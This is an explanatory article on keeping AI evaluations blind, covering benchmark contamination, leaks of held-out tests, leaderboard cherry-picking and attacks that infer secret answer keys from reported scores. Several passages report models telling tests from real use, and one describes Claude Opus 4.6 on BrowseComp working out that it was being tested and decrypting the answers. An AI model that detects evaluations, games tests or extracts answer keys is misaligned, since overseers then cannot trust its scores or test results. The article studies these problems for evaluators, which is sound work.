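# Can AI Evaluation Teams Be Kept Blind to the Systems and Data They Test?

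## What blind testing means and which parties it keeps apart

Blind testing means running a test so that some of the people involved do not know something that could distort the result. In a drug trial, patients may not know whether their pills contain the drug or a placebo. In the testing of artificial intelligence (AI), the people who built a system may not know the questions, or the people marking the answers may not know which system wrote them. An information barrier is any arrangement of rules, people, rooms or machines meant to stop specified information passing between two groups. Law firms, banks, software companies and hospitals used such barriers long before chatbot testing began. In AI testing, the two main parties are the developer, which is the organisation that built the model, and the evaluator, which is the person or organisation that tests it. Some evaluators are independent,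 and others are employed by the developer.

### One test, from question to grade

First Proof, a non-profit project run by university mathematicians, tests whether AI systems can prove research-level statements. In its informal first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and let anyone work on them for a week. The Harvard Mathematics Department reported that it was sometimes hard to tell afterwards how much the AI had done without mathematicians' help. For the second round, the organisers ran the test themselves.

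Working mathematicians wrote the problems for *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each contributed one from their own research, with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They agreed to take no work from AI companies between March and September, and not to discuss their problem with any AI system except under zero data retention, a developer's promise not to store the questions sent to its model. In late April the candidate problems were tried on several models under that promise, and none solved any of the ten that went into the final test. The organisers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of these trials because OpenAI did not offer it with zero data retention.

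The test ran from 28 May to 1 June. First Proof started each of four systems on a cloud machine that it controlled, copied in a file with the ten problems and allowed 24 hours with no human help. Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work, and the fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. All four used an API (application programming interface) to send text to models on their owners' servers and get answers back. So OpenAI did receive the problems during the test, through the same model that the organisers had kept away from the problems in April. This probably did little harm. The model was already on public sale and First Proof published the problems on 10 June, so they only had to be kept from OpenAI until the run began.

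Thirty specialists then graded the answers, with two or three assigned to each answer. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names (Ocelot, Badger, Marmot), and only the editors knew which system each name referred to. This did not fully disguise the systems. One referee of the first problem noticed that an answer resembled another they had already marked, and both came from entries built on the same OpenAI model. One referee also weakened their own anonymity by complaining that an answer had failed to cite "mine".

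The editors knew which system had produced each answer when they combined the referees' reports into a single verdict on it, so this last step was not blind. First Proof had also taken unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it used none of that money to pay the editors. Readers can check the verdicts for bias by comparing them with the reports, because First Proof published both online, along with the answers and logs.

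### Five kinds of blindness

Several different barriers were at work in that test, and others were missing. The table separates them.

| Who is blind | To what | Error it prevents | First Proof, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The test questions and answers | A score raised by training or tuning on the test | Yes, until the run began |
| Evaluator | The model's weights | Theft or leak of the model | Yes |
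| Grader | Which model wrote an answer | Marks that follow the grader's expectations | Referees yes, editors no |
| Auditor | What fault, if any, to expect | Finding only what one was told to look for | Does not apply |
| Model | The fact that it is under test | Behaviour that appears only during tests | Nobody tried |

A held-out test keeps its questions or answers hidden from the developer. This guards against contamination, in which test material reaches the model and the score then overstates the model's ability. Contamination usually happens in training. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the usual case as a model reproducing a solution from its training data, but they also follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. First Proof's second problem falls in the middle. It was unpublished, but three of the four systems solved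 it by adapting its author's published proof of a related theorem. Test material can also reach a system during the test if the system can search the web. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of the five systems in First Proof's next round, in October, had search switched on. This was acceptable only because the proofs were not online.

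A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Keeping the weights from the evaluator protects the developer's property and keeps a possibly dangerous model from spreading, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. The table includes this kind of blinding because it conflicts with keeping the questions from the developer. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, an evaluator can run the test on its own computers and the developer never sees a question. With a closed model, either the evaluator has to reveal the questions or the developer has to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that an API shows the developer every question in plain text, and they know of no outside evaluator who has received a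 leading model's weights to keep a test secret.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict in set notation. P<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem if these two sets overlap, as when an evaluator needs weights that the developer wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if what the evaluator wants to keep private, P<sub>E</sub>, also overlaps with what the owner requires, R<sub>M</sub>. This second overlap would arise if a developer disputed a damaging result and asked to see the questions.

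Medical researchers have studied the blinding of graders more than any other kind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* describes observer bias as the conscious or unconscious bias of an assessor who knows which patients had the new treatment, and says it often favours that treatment. A grader who admires one AI company could favour its systems in the same way, especially when marking calls for judgement. A multiple-choice test scored by a program leaves much less room for this bias.

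An audit is an investigation of a model, and sometimes of the company behind it, by people who are supposed to judge it independently. In a blind audit, nobody has told the auditors what, if anything, is wrong. This matters because confirming a known fault is far easier than finding an unknown one, and a regulator who relies on audits needs auditors who can find unknown faults. Researchers measure this ability with an auditing game, in which one team, called the red team, plants a hidden fault in a model and another team tries to find it. Elsewhere in AI, and in computer security, a red team attacks a system to find its faults and may know a great deal about it.

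Blinding the model itself, so that it cannot tell a test from real use, has no close parallel in a bank or a law firm. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the report's findings that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. This may not matter much in a mathematics test, where the evaluator wants the model's best effort anyway. But when the test is whether a model will help with a crime or deceive its user, a model that detects the test can pass it and still behave differently with customers, however well the evaluator hid the questions beforehand.

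### Two meanings of "double-blind"

In medicine, blinding means hiding which treatment each participant received. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, lists patients, carers, data collectors, outcome assessors, analysts and manuscript writers among the people a trial can blind. People disagree about which two groups "double-blind" refers to. In *Who knew?*, Lang and Stroup (2020) cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of groups when asked what the term meant, and a review of 83 published "double-blind" trials in which 41 did not identify anyone as blinded. They count eleven groups that a trial might blind, which makes 55 possible pairs. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, the 2010 edition of CONSORT, the main reporting standard for trials, told authors to abandon the term. Lang and Stroup would replace it with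 a table headed "Who Knew" that lists each group, what the trial withheld from it, how, and whether the blinding broke down.

AI developers began using the word in a different sense in 2026, when Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model close to the leading edge. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explained in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's questions. The pilots did this with a secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts what it works on so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. They did not hide which model was under test. In one pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) knew that it was testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Trask and colleagues record that AVERI's own staff judged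 the answers. A medical statistician would call those graders unblinded. The AI sense of the word covers the first two rows of the table and the medical sense has most in common with the third, so a test can be double-blind in one sense and unblinded in the other.

The word "blind" is also used in other ways. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) calls its refereeing double blind in the sense used by academic journals, where author and referee do not know each other's names. The US standards agency NIST, in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, offers tests on "blind data", which it keeps in a sequestered environment to limit the risk of contamination. In each case, readers need to know who did not know what, which is rarely clear from the label alone.

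### Clean rooms and ethical walls

In software, a clean room is a way to build a compatible product without copying the original. One team studies the original and writes a specification that describes what it does but includes none of its code. A second team, which never sees the original, builds from the specification alone. If the two products later look alike, the company can argue that its programmers had nothing to copy from. The specification should be the only information that passes from the first team to the second, and a court can read it afterwards. Similarly, a developer may learn which skill a held-out test measures but must not learn the questions.

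An ethical wall (a "Chinese wall" in older sources) is an information barrier inside a single firm that serves clients, or runs businesses, with conflicting interests. A law firm that hires a lawyer from the opposing side may deny that lawyer access to the case files and forbid colleagues to discuss the case with them. A bank separates the staff who advise on a secret takeover from the staff who trade shares. The people on both sides of the wall work for the same employer, which may profit if information leaks, and no specification records what passed between them. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's own testing team, which has to keep its test questions from the colleagues who train the model.

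### What blindness costs

An evaluator who knows less about a system may find fewer of its faults. An evaluator using an API usually has black-box access, meaning that it sees only what the model writes. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal computations, which allows stronger methods of looking for faults. Bucknall and colleagues say evaluators may also need a version of the model without its safety training, to measure the worst it could do, and proof that the version they test is the one customers will get. They use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to show why access to training data matters. GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, but people have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online. An evaluator who can't see the training data cannot tell whether the unicorn shows a general ability or reflects similar drawings in that data. *Toward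 Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's scheme for grading audits, which ties higher levels of assurance to deeper access.

This drawback applies to some kinds of blindness much more than others. Withholding the weights limits the tools an auditor can use. An auditor who isn't told which fault to expect can still use all of them, with full access to the weights, the training data and the building.

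Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a test. In AVERI's pilot, the questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they stayed secret afterwards. Trask and colleagues published no score. Readers learn that the technical setup worked but cannot judge whether the questions were good or the marking was fair.

First Proof avoided this by publishing everything, but it could not then reuse its questions and needed ten new ones for October. The best harness solved nine of them and OpenAI's newest model solved seven, and First Proof (2026) reported that each had gained two since June. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because the problems and the scoring rules both changed. Some of the gain may come from easier problems. Running the new models on June's problems would not settle this, because the solutions have been online since 10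 June.

### What to ask of any barrier

Evidence about information barriers comes from courtrooms, trading floors and hospitals as well as from AI companies. The same questions apply to all of it, including whether the barrier held. A written policy shows only that someone intended the barrier to hold.

Most leaks leave no trace that the injured party can see, and some come to light by accident. In November 2026 the software company Notion said that a breach at Fireworks AI, a firm that runs AI models for other businesses, had exposed a dataset containing some Notion customers' chats. According to Notion, Fireworks had kept the data despite a contract for zero data retention. Robinson (2026), in *Notion AI chats surface in Fireworks breach, testing what zero retention covers*, notes that Fireworks' public bulletins do not address that account. If Notion is right, Fireworks had broken its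 promise before the breach, and it took the breach to reveal this. An evaluator who sends secret questions under the same kind of promise is no better able to tell whether it has been broken.

An information wall in a bank separates people, and an investigator can question them and check records of their messages and trades. AI testing differs because a test question can get into a model's training data through a bulk copy of old logs, without anyone having read it or meant any harm.

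## Where AI test questions have leaked, and how leaks are detected

Public test questions reach training data without anyone breaking a rule. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, and AI developers train their models on the same software. OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company checked could reproduce, for some problems, either the human programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it, because the marking sometimes depended on details that the statement left out.

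The most direct way to catch a leak is to try to get a model to recite test material. If it does, the leak is hard to dispute. If it doesn't, the evaluator learns little, because a model can gain from a problem it has seen without being able to repeat it. The filters developers use to keep test material out of training data are also imperfect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 warns that contamination may have inflated the model's score of 99.79% on a 2025 school mathematics competition.

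Held-out tests are meant to prevent this, but some have also leaked or nearly leaked, in ways that have little to do with copying from the web.

### FrontierMath and its owner

The research group Epoch AI produced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and announced it in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model from its own runs of the test, and it became public that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

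According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI, whose models would be tested on the benchmark, had commissioned 300 problems for it and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions of all but 50, and would get only the statements of those 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was paying, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

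The only safeguard against OpenAI training on that copy was a promise. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A company could keep such a promise and still test every trial version of a model on the problems, then continue with whichever version did best. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, but outsiders cannot check.

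Epoch later added a harder group of problems, Tier 4, and withheld a larger share of it from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had by the time of that model. OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It had both the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, but neither for the other 20.

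The word "entirely" needs a qualification. In January 2026, Epoch had trouble reaching GPT-5.2 Pro through the API, so its staff entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. This sent the statements of the 20 held-out problems, but not their solutions, to OpenAI's servers along with the rest. Epoch was more careful with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran on Fireworks AI's servers "for data security", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Notion later accused Fireworks of keeping data it had promised to delete. Nothing connects that accusation to FrontierMath, but Epoch still had to rely on a company's promise to protect the problems, in this case Fireworks's instead of DeepSeek's.

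### Puzzles sent to developers' servers

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests run by a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation publishes some of the puzzles but keeps a private set for a competition and a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models.

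*ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, explains that these puzzles are only semi-private because they have to be sent to the developers' servers. The foundation requires zero data retention from every developer and leaves web search switched off, but accepts that some material may leak over time. As a further defence, it releases a new version of the test about once a year.

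Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that the training of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, had included a lot of ARC material. The ARC Prize Foundation's test software sends each grid as rows of digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours. But the model's written reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether Google had included the material on purpose, or how much it had raised the score.

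This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but hardly any evidence that the semi-private puzzles leaked. The colour code appears throughout the published puzzles, which the foundation releases for training. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues worry that a model can now prepare for a private set by practising on a public set that closely resembles it. The test may therefore have lost part of its value even if the information barrier held perfectly.

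To watch for real leaks, the foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1 the public puzzles are easier, so a shrinking gap would suggest that models had come across the semi-private ones. In ARC-AGI-3 the public puzzles are harder, so the same leak would widen the gap. The foundation also checks outside entries this way, accepting a new score only if the two results agree to within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The wider limits allow for sets of unequal difficulty. An honest entry could miss the 3-point limit through bad luck, because three points is fewer than four of the 120 semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

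### Answers found during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025) measured how often models with web access come across the answers while taking a test. They ran three search tools from Perplexity on three question sets and logged every page the tools retrieved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, each tool retrieved a copy of the test with answers for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 2% and 4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

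Their second experiment is more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools did better on questions where they had found a leaked copy, but those questions might have been easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosted the copies, and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which difficulty can't explain because the questions were identical both times. Over the whole exam, the effect is at most half a point, but that could still reorder a ranking in which leading models are a point or two apart.

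These rates are probably too low, because the detection method flagged only Hugging Face addresses containing the test's name and missed copies elsewhere. For Humanity's Last Exam, it searched for the letters "hle", which would also match unrelated addresses containing a word like "athlete". Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's search tools almost never opened a Hugging Face page, so the figures describe Perplexity's tools, not AI search in general.

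The official copies of two of the tests were behind a registration page, but people who had registered posted their own copies. Test authors also plant a "canary", a unique string of characters that marks a file for developers to leave out of their training data. Han and colleagues found copies with the canary removed.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found the same problem in logs of their own tests. One of those tests, Cybench, is a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the goal is to find a hidden code. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the code or a walkthrough online three times, and its o3 did so once. NIST found no such cases among the other models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

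Turning off the web would prevent all of this, but some tests measure how well a model searches the web. BrowseComp has 1,266 problems that test whether a model can find obscure facts. In February 2026 Anthropic published a score of 86.81% for a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. A month later it ran a better detector over the logs and found 11 problems that the agents had solved in an unintended way. It blocked the leaked pages and reran those 11 problems. The agents still solved eight, and the corrected score was 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such problems for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved only five of them on the rerun.

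In two of the 11 Opus cases, the model worked out that it was probably taking a test, identified which one, and obtained the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that it tried the same thing on 16 other problems and failed. Unintended solutions occurred on 0.87% of problems when several agents worked together, against 0.24% for a single agent. Anthropic did not count the model's behavior as a safety failure, since nobody had told it to avoid such pages. The effect on the score was tiny, but hiding the source of the questions is a weak barrier if the model can find it by searching, and Anthropic's first detector had missed these cases.

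Research is not always easy to distinguish from leakage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. Epoch AI counted the solution, and its rules allow models to look up mathematical papers. The score is legitimate, but on that problem it measures an easier task than the author intended.

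### Twenty-seven private attempts

A developer can also improve its published score without seeing any questions in advance, by taking a test many times in private and publishing only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These visitors are blind to which models they are grading, but developers could see their scores, and some could try out unreleased models before deciding which to make public.

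In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They used records of about two million votes on 243 models. To spot the private entries, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site, along with the unnamed models' answers about their identity. Those answers can be wrong, so the count of 27 may not be exact. In their simulations, entering ten versions and keeping the best added about 100 points to a developer's Arena score.

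Developers also received the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of everything typed into the site, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture.

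Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they say they began it after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model to visitors less often than its rivals' models. Their main proposals don't depend on which side is right. They want the site to publish every score, including those from private versions, and to cap how many versions a developer may test at once.

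### How much a leak adds

In all these cases, someone had to estimate the leak's effect afterwards. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) leaked a test deliberately in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch on text that included a chosen number of copies of the MATH test, from zero to 3,162. MATH contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

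Scores barely changed with up to about ten copies, but rose to nearly perfect at around 100. The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with the text reworded and the other with only the numbers changed. Scores on both fell to roughly zero, the level at which uncontaminated models had scored throughout. The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to the altered problems.

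The test runs to about 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion of them. So 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data, far more than an accidental leak would contribute to a commercial model's. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training for longer on fresh text diluted the effect. But larger models gained more from a given number of copies, and the largest in the experiment had 344 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model. The study also put the leaked material into the first and longest stage of training. A developer that used test problems in the shorter, more targeted stages that follow might get more out of fewer copies. The experiment therefore shows how the effect varies with the number of copies, model size and length of training, but its thresholds should not be applied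 to GPT-5.

Two of the findings help with detection. Nearly all the models that had seen one copy of the test predicted its text better than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training would allow, even though one copy did not raise their scores. An evaluator could check for this, but would need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which developers of closed models often withhold. Memorised solutions were also fragile. When the researchers made the models choose their words more randomly, the scores of the heavily contaminated ones fell by a factor of up to 40, and long solutions broke down sooner than short ones. This second check suits FrontierMath poorly, because the benchmark marks only the final answer, which is often a single number.

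Rewording questions to check for leaks also works on commercial models, if someone can write good variants. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he suggested a different and harder version, which the model also solved. It could not have done so just by memorising the original answer. This checked only one of 48 problems, and most of the others would also need an expert to write a variant.

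### Comparing seen and unseen problems

When a developer has only part of a test, an evaluator can compare its model's scores on that part and on the rest. If the developer trained on its part, the model should do better there. FrontierMath is the best public example, and Epoch AI has reported both scores for three OpenAI models. The GPT-5 Pro figures, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, count a problem as solved if the model solved it in either of two runs.

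| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | OpenAI did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |

On Tier 4, the models did worse on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch AI wrote that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. That is true, but a sample this small would probably show none even if there were a fair amount of over-fitting.

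Suppose that the two groups of problems are equally hard and that the leak did nothing. Chance alone would still produce some difference between the scores. Its typical size, the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>2</sub>) )

where p is the share of problems the model solves overall and n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, so p is 0.375. With groups of 28 and 20, the standard error comes to 0.142, or about 14 points. By the usual convention a difference counts as statistically significant when it is about twice that (1.96 times, to be exact), which here means 28 points. And a leak that really added 28 points would reach the threshold only about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of noticing it, the leak would have to add about 40 points.

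Tiers 1–3 have more problems, so the threshold there falls to about 15 points. The observed 10-point advantage on problems whose solutions OpenAI had is therefore compatible with anything from no inflation to more than 20 points of it. The comparison can also measure only the effect of having the solutions, because OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems. If OpenAI had worked out its own answers to the other 53, scores on both sets would have risen together.

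An evaluator would need nearly 400 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point inflation in scores, but FrontierMath now has only 338 in total.

The other weakness is that the two groups of problems may not be equally hard, which adding more problems would not fix. The Tier 4 results suggest that they aren't. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better than the formula above, gives a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's. For GPT-5.4 Pro it gives about 7%, which agrees with Epoch AI's statement that the difference was not significant. A leak can't explain why a model did *better* on problems that its developer had not been given. Most likely, the 20 held-out problems are easier, at least for these models. All three models show the pattern, but they worked on the same 48 problems, so this is much weaker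 confirmation than three separate tests would be.

A leak can go unnoticed if the held-out problems are easier than the others. For example, the table would look the same if GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved half of the held-out problems and only 5% of the others without a leak, and training on the solutions had then raised the 5% to 18%.

A better argument for OpenAI, from the same figures, is that GPT-5.2 Pro failed 23 of the 28 problems whose full solutions OpenAI had. It scored 18% on them, so a leak can have added at most 18 points, however difficult the two groups of problems were. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on 100 copies of a test got nearly everything right, so a model drilled on the Tier 4 solutions should have solved far more than five of the 28. This argument rules out heavy training on the solutions but not light exposure, and it gets weaker as scores rise.

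An evaluator could also correct for difficulty by running a model from a company that had access to neither group of problems. If a Google or Anthropic model also scores 30 points higher on the 20 held-out problems, those problems are easier, and the evaluator would then check whether OpenAI's model departs from that pattern. Epoch has the data to do this for dozens of models. The correction would be rough with only 48 problems, but it would address the worst flaw in the raw comparison.

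It may be too late to learn much more from FrontierMath by comparing scores on the problems OpenAI has with scores on the rest. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of a revised version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic had no copy of the problems, so a model did not need one to rank first. Later that year OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. The revised Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems, so the model failed only one, which is too few to show a meaningful difference between the two groups. The same announcement reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so the ARC Prize Foundation's comparison of public and semi-private scores can no longer show much difference either. Epoch AI's results page for the revised test, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, does not separate scores on the problems OpenAI has from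 scores on the rest.

If a model solves almost every problem its developer never had, the developer's access to the other problems cannot have raised the model's score much. This does not show whether leaks raised older scores, and it will not rule out an effect on the next test, where models will again fail often enough for a leak to matter.

### What secrecy cost FrontierMath

The June 2026 revision of FrontierMath followed an audit that led Epoch AI to correct 135 problems and remove 12, together 42% of the total. When Epoch published an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

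Faults in FrontierMath went unnoticed partly because only Epoch, its reviewers and OpenAI could see the answers, and Epoch and its reviewers had already approved them. Some faults surfaced only when models became good enough to give correct answers that differed from the answer key. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found two faulty Tier 4 problems and raised the scores of several models. Public tests can have faults too: OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test with a public set, are broken.

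The errors also cast doubt on the comparison of seen and unseen problems, because all the scores in the table come from the uncorrected version. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. If the 28 problems had more of these errors than the 20, that alone would have lowered the score on the 28.

Errors in the answer key can help reveal a leak, however. A model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the solutions would tend to give the wrong answer wherever the copy was wrong, while a model that solved the problems itself would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Correcting the key would then lower the first model's score on those problems and raise other models' scores. Epoch AI reported that all scores rose after the revision and that the rankings stayed much the same, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI. Checking the old answers problem by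 problem would be more precise than any comparison of average scores, and it would not require the two groups of problems to be equally hard.

Epoch AI's newer tests avoid leaked answers by using questions that nobody has answered. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that were open in August 2026, to be proved or disproved in a form that a computer can check. Another collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, comes with programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Epoch sells access to those programs and has committed to offering it to everyone on the same terms. A developer that buys access gets no answers, but it does learn whether each attempt was right.

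## How much a secret test gives away through its scores

A developer learns something about a held-out test from the scores the evaluator reports, even if the test's contents stay secret. One score reveals very little, but developers test many versions of a model and change their work in response to the results. After enough rounds, the scores can rise without the model getting any better.

### Counting the bits

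The number of possible scores limits how much one score can reveal. A test of 400 questions marked right or wrong has 401 possible scores, so one score reveals at most log<sub>2</sub>(401), or about 8.6 bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Rounding to a whole percentage leaves 101 possible scores and at most 6.7 bits. If the 400 questions are yes-or-no, the answer key contains 400 bits, and a developer would need at least 47 unrounded scores to work out the whole key.

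These limits apply only to a total. An evaluator who tells the developer which questions the model got right gives away the whole key to a yes-or-no test at once. Some scoring rules reveal nearly as much. Under log loss, a model states a probability for each possible answer and is penalized most for confident mistakes. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, showed that a single log-loss score, reported to unlimited precision, can reveal every correct answer. The attacker chooses the probabilities so that each possible answer key would produce a different score. Versions of the attack also work with limited precision and added noise.

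*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the ARC Prize organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles. Each score can reveal at most 6.7 bits, so together they could have leaked up to 67,000 bits. The organisers acknowledged the risk, but the scores went to many different teams, so the true leak may have been tiny.

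### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, the number Singh and colleagues counted for Meta on Chatbot Arena, and each has a true accuracy of 50%. On 400 questions, chance gives each score a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring version will get about 55%. A developer that publishes this score overstates its model's accuracy by about 5 points without having cheated in any obvious way.

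The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions, and would be about 4 points with ten versions and 6 with a hundred. The size of the test matters more. With 27 versions, the overstatement would be 14 points on a test of 48 questions, the number of unpublished problems in FrontierMath's original Tier 4, but only one point on a test of 10,000. Versions of the same model also tend to fail the same questions, which reduces the overstatement. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve it.

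Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured something similar with real models. They used two automatic tools to search for good prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, then scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate set of questions. Reporting the best prompt's score on that set overstated performance by 1 to 3 points on average. That figure is relative to the average of the whole shortlist, so part of the gap may reflect a better prompt rather than luck. They also repeatedly chose the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half. The best prompt's reported score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above the score from this method.

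### Scoring 60% with no ability

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how an attacker can infer a test's secret answers from scores. The attacker fills in k answer sheets at random for a test of n yes-or-no questions and submits them all. The attacker then keeps the sheets that scored at least half and answers each question the way most of those sheets did. A slightly better version also uses the sheets that scored under half, after flipping every answer on them.

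The expected gain follows from two steps. A random sheet gets half the questions right on average, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). The average distance from half, in either direction, is 0.8 standard errors, or about 0.4/√n. After the flipping, every sheet is above half, so its chance of being right on any given question is about

1/2 + 0.4/√n

With 1,000 questions that is 51.3%, hardly better than a coin. The second step is the majority vote. Among k sheets, the right answer leads an even split by 0.4k/√n votes on average, while chance moves the count by about √k/2 votes. The lead is therefore 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations. Each standard deviation of lead, when the lead is small, adds about 0.4 to the probability that the majority is right. Multiplying the two (0.8 × 0.4, or exactly 1/π before rounding) gives an expected score of

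1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

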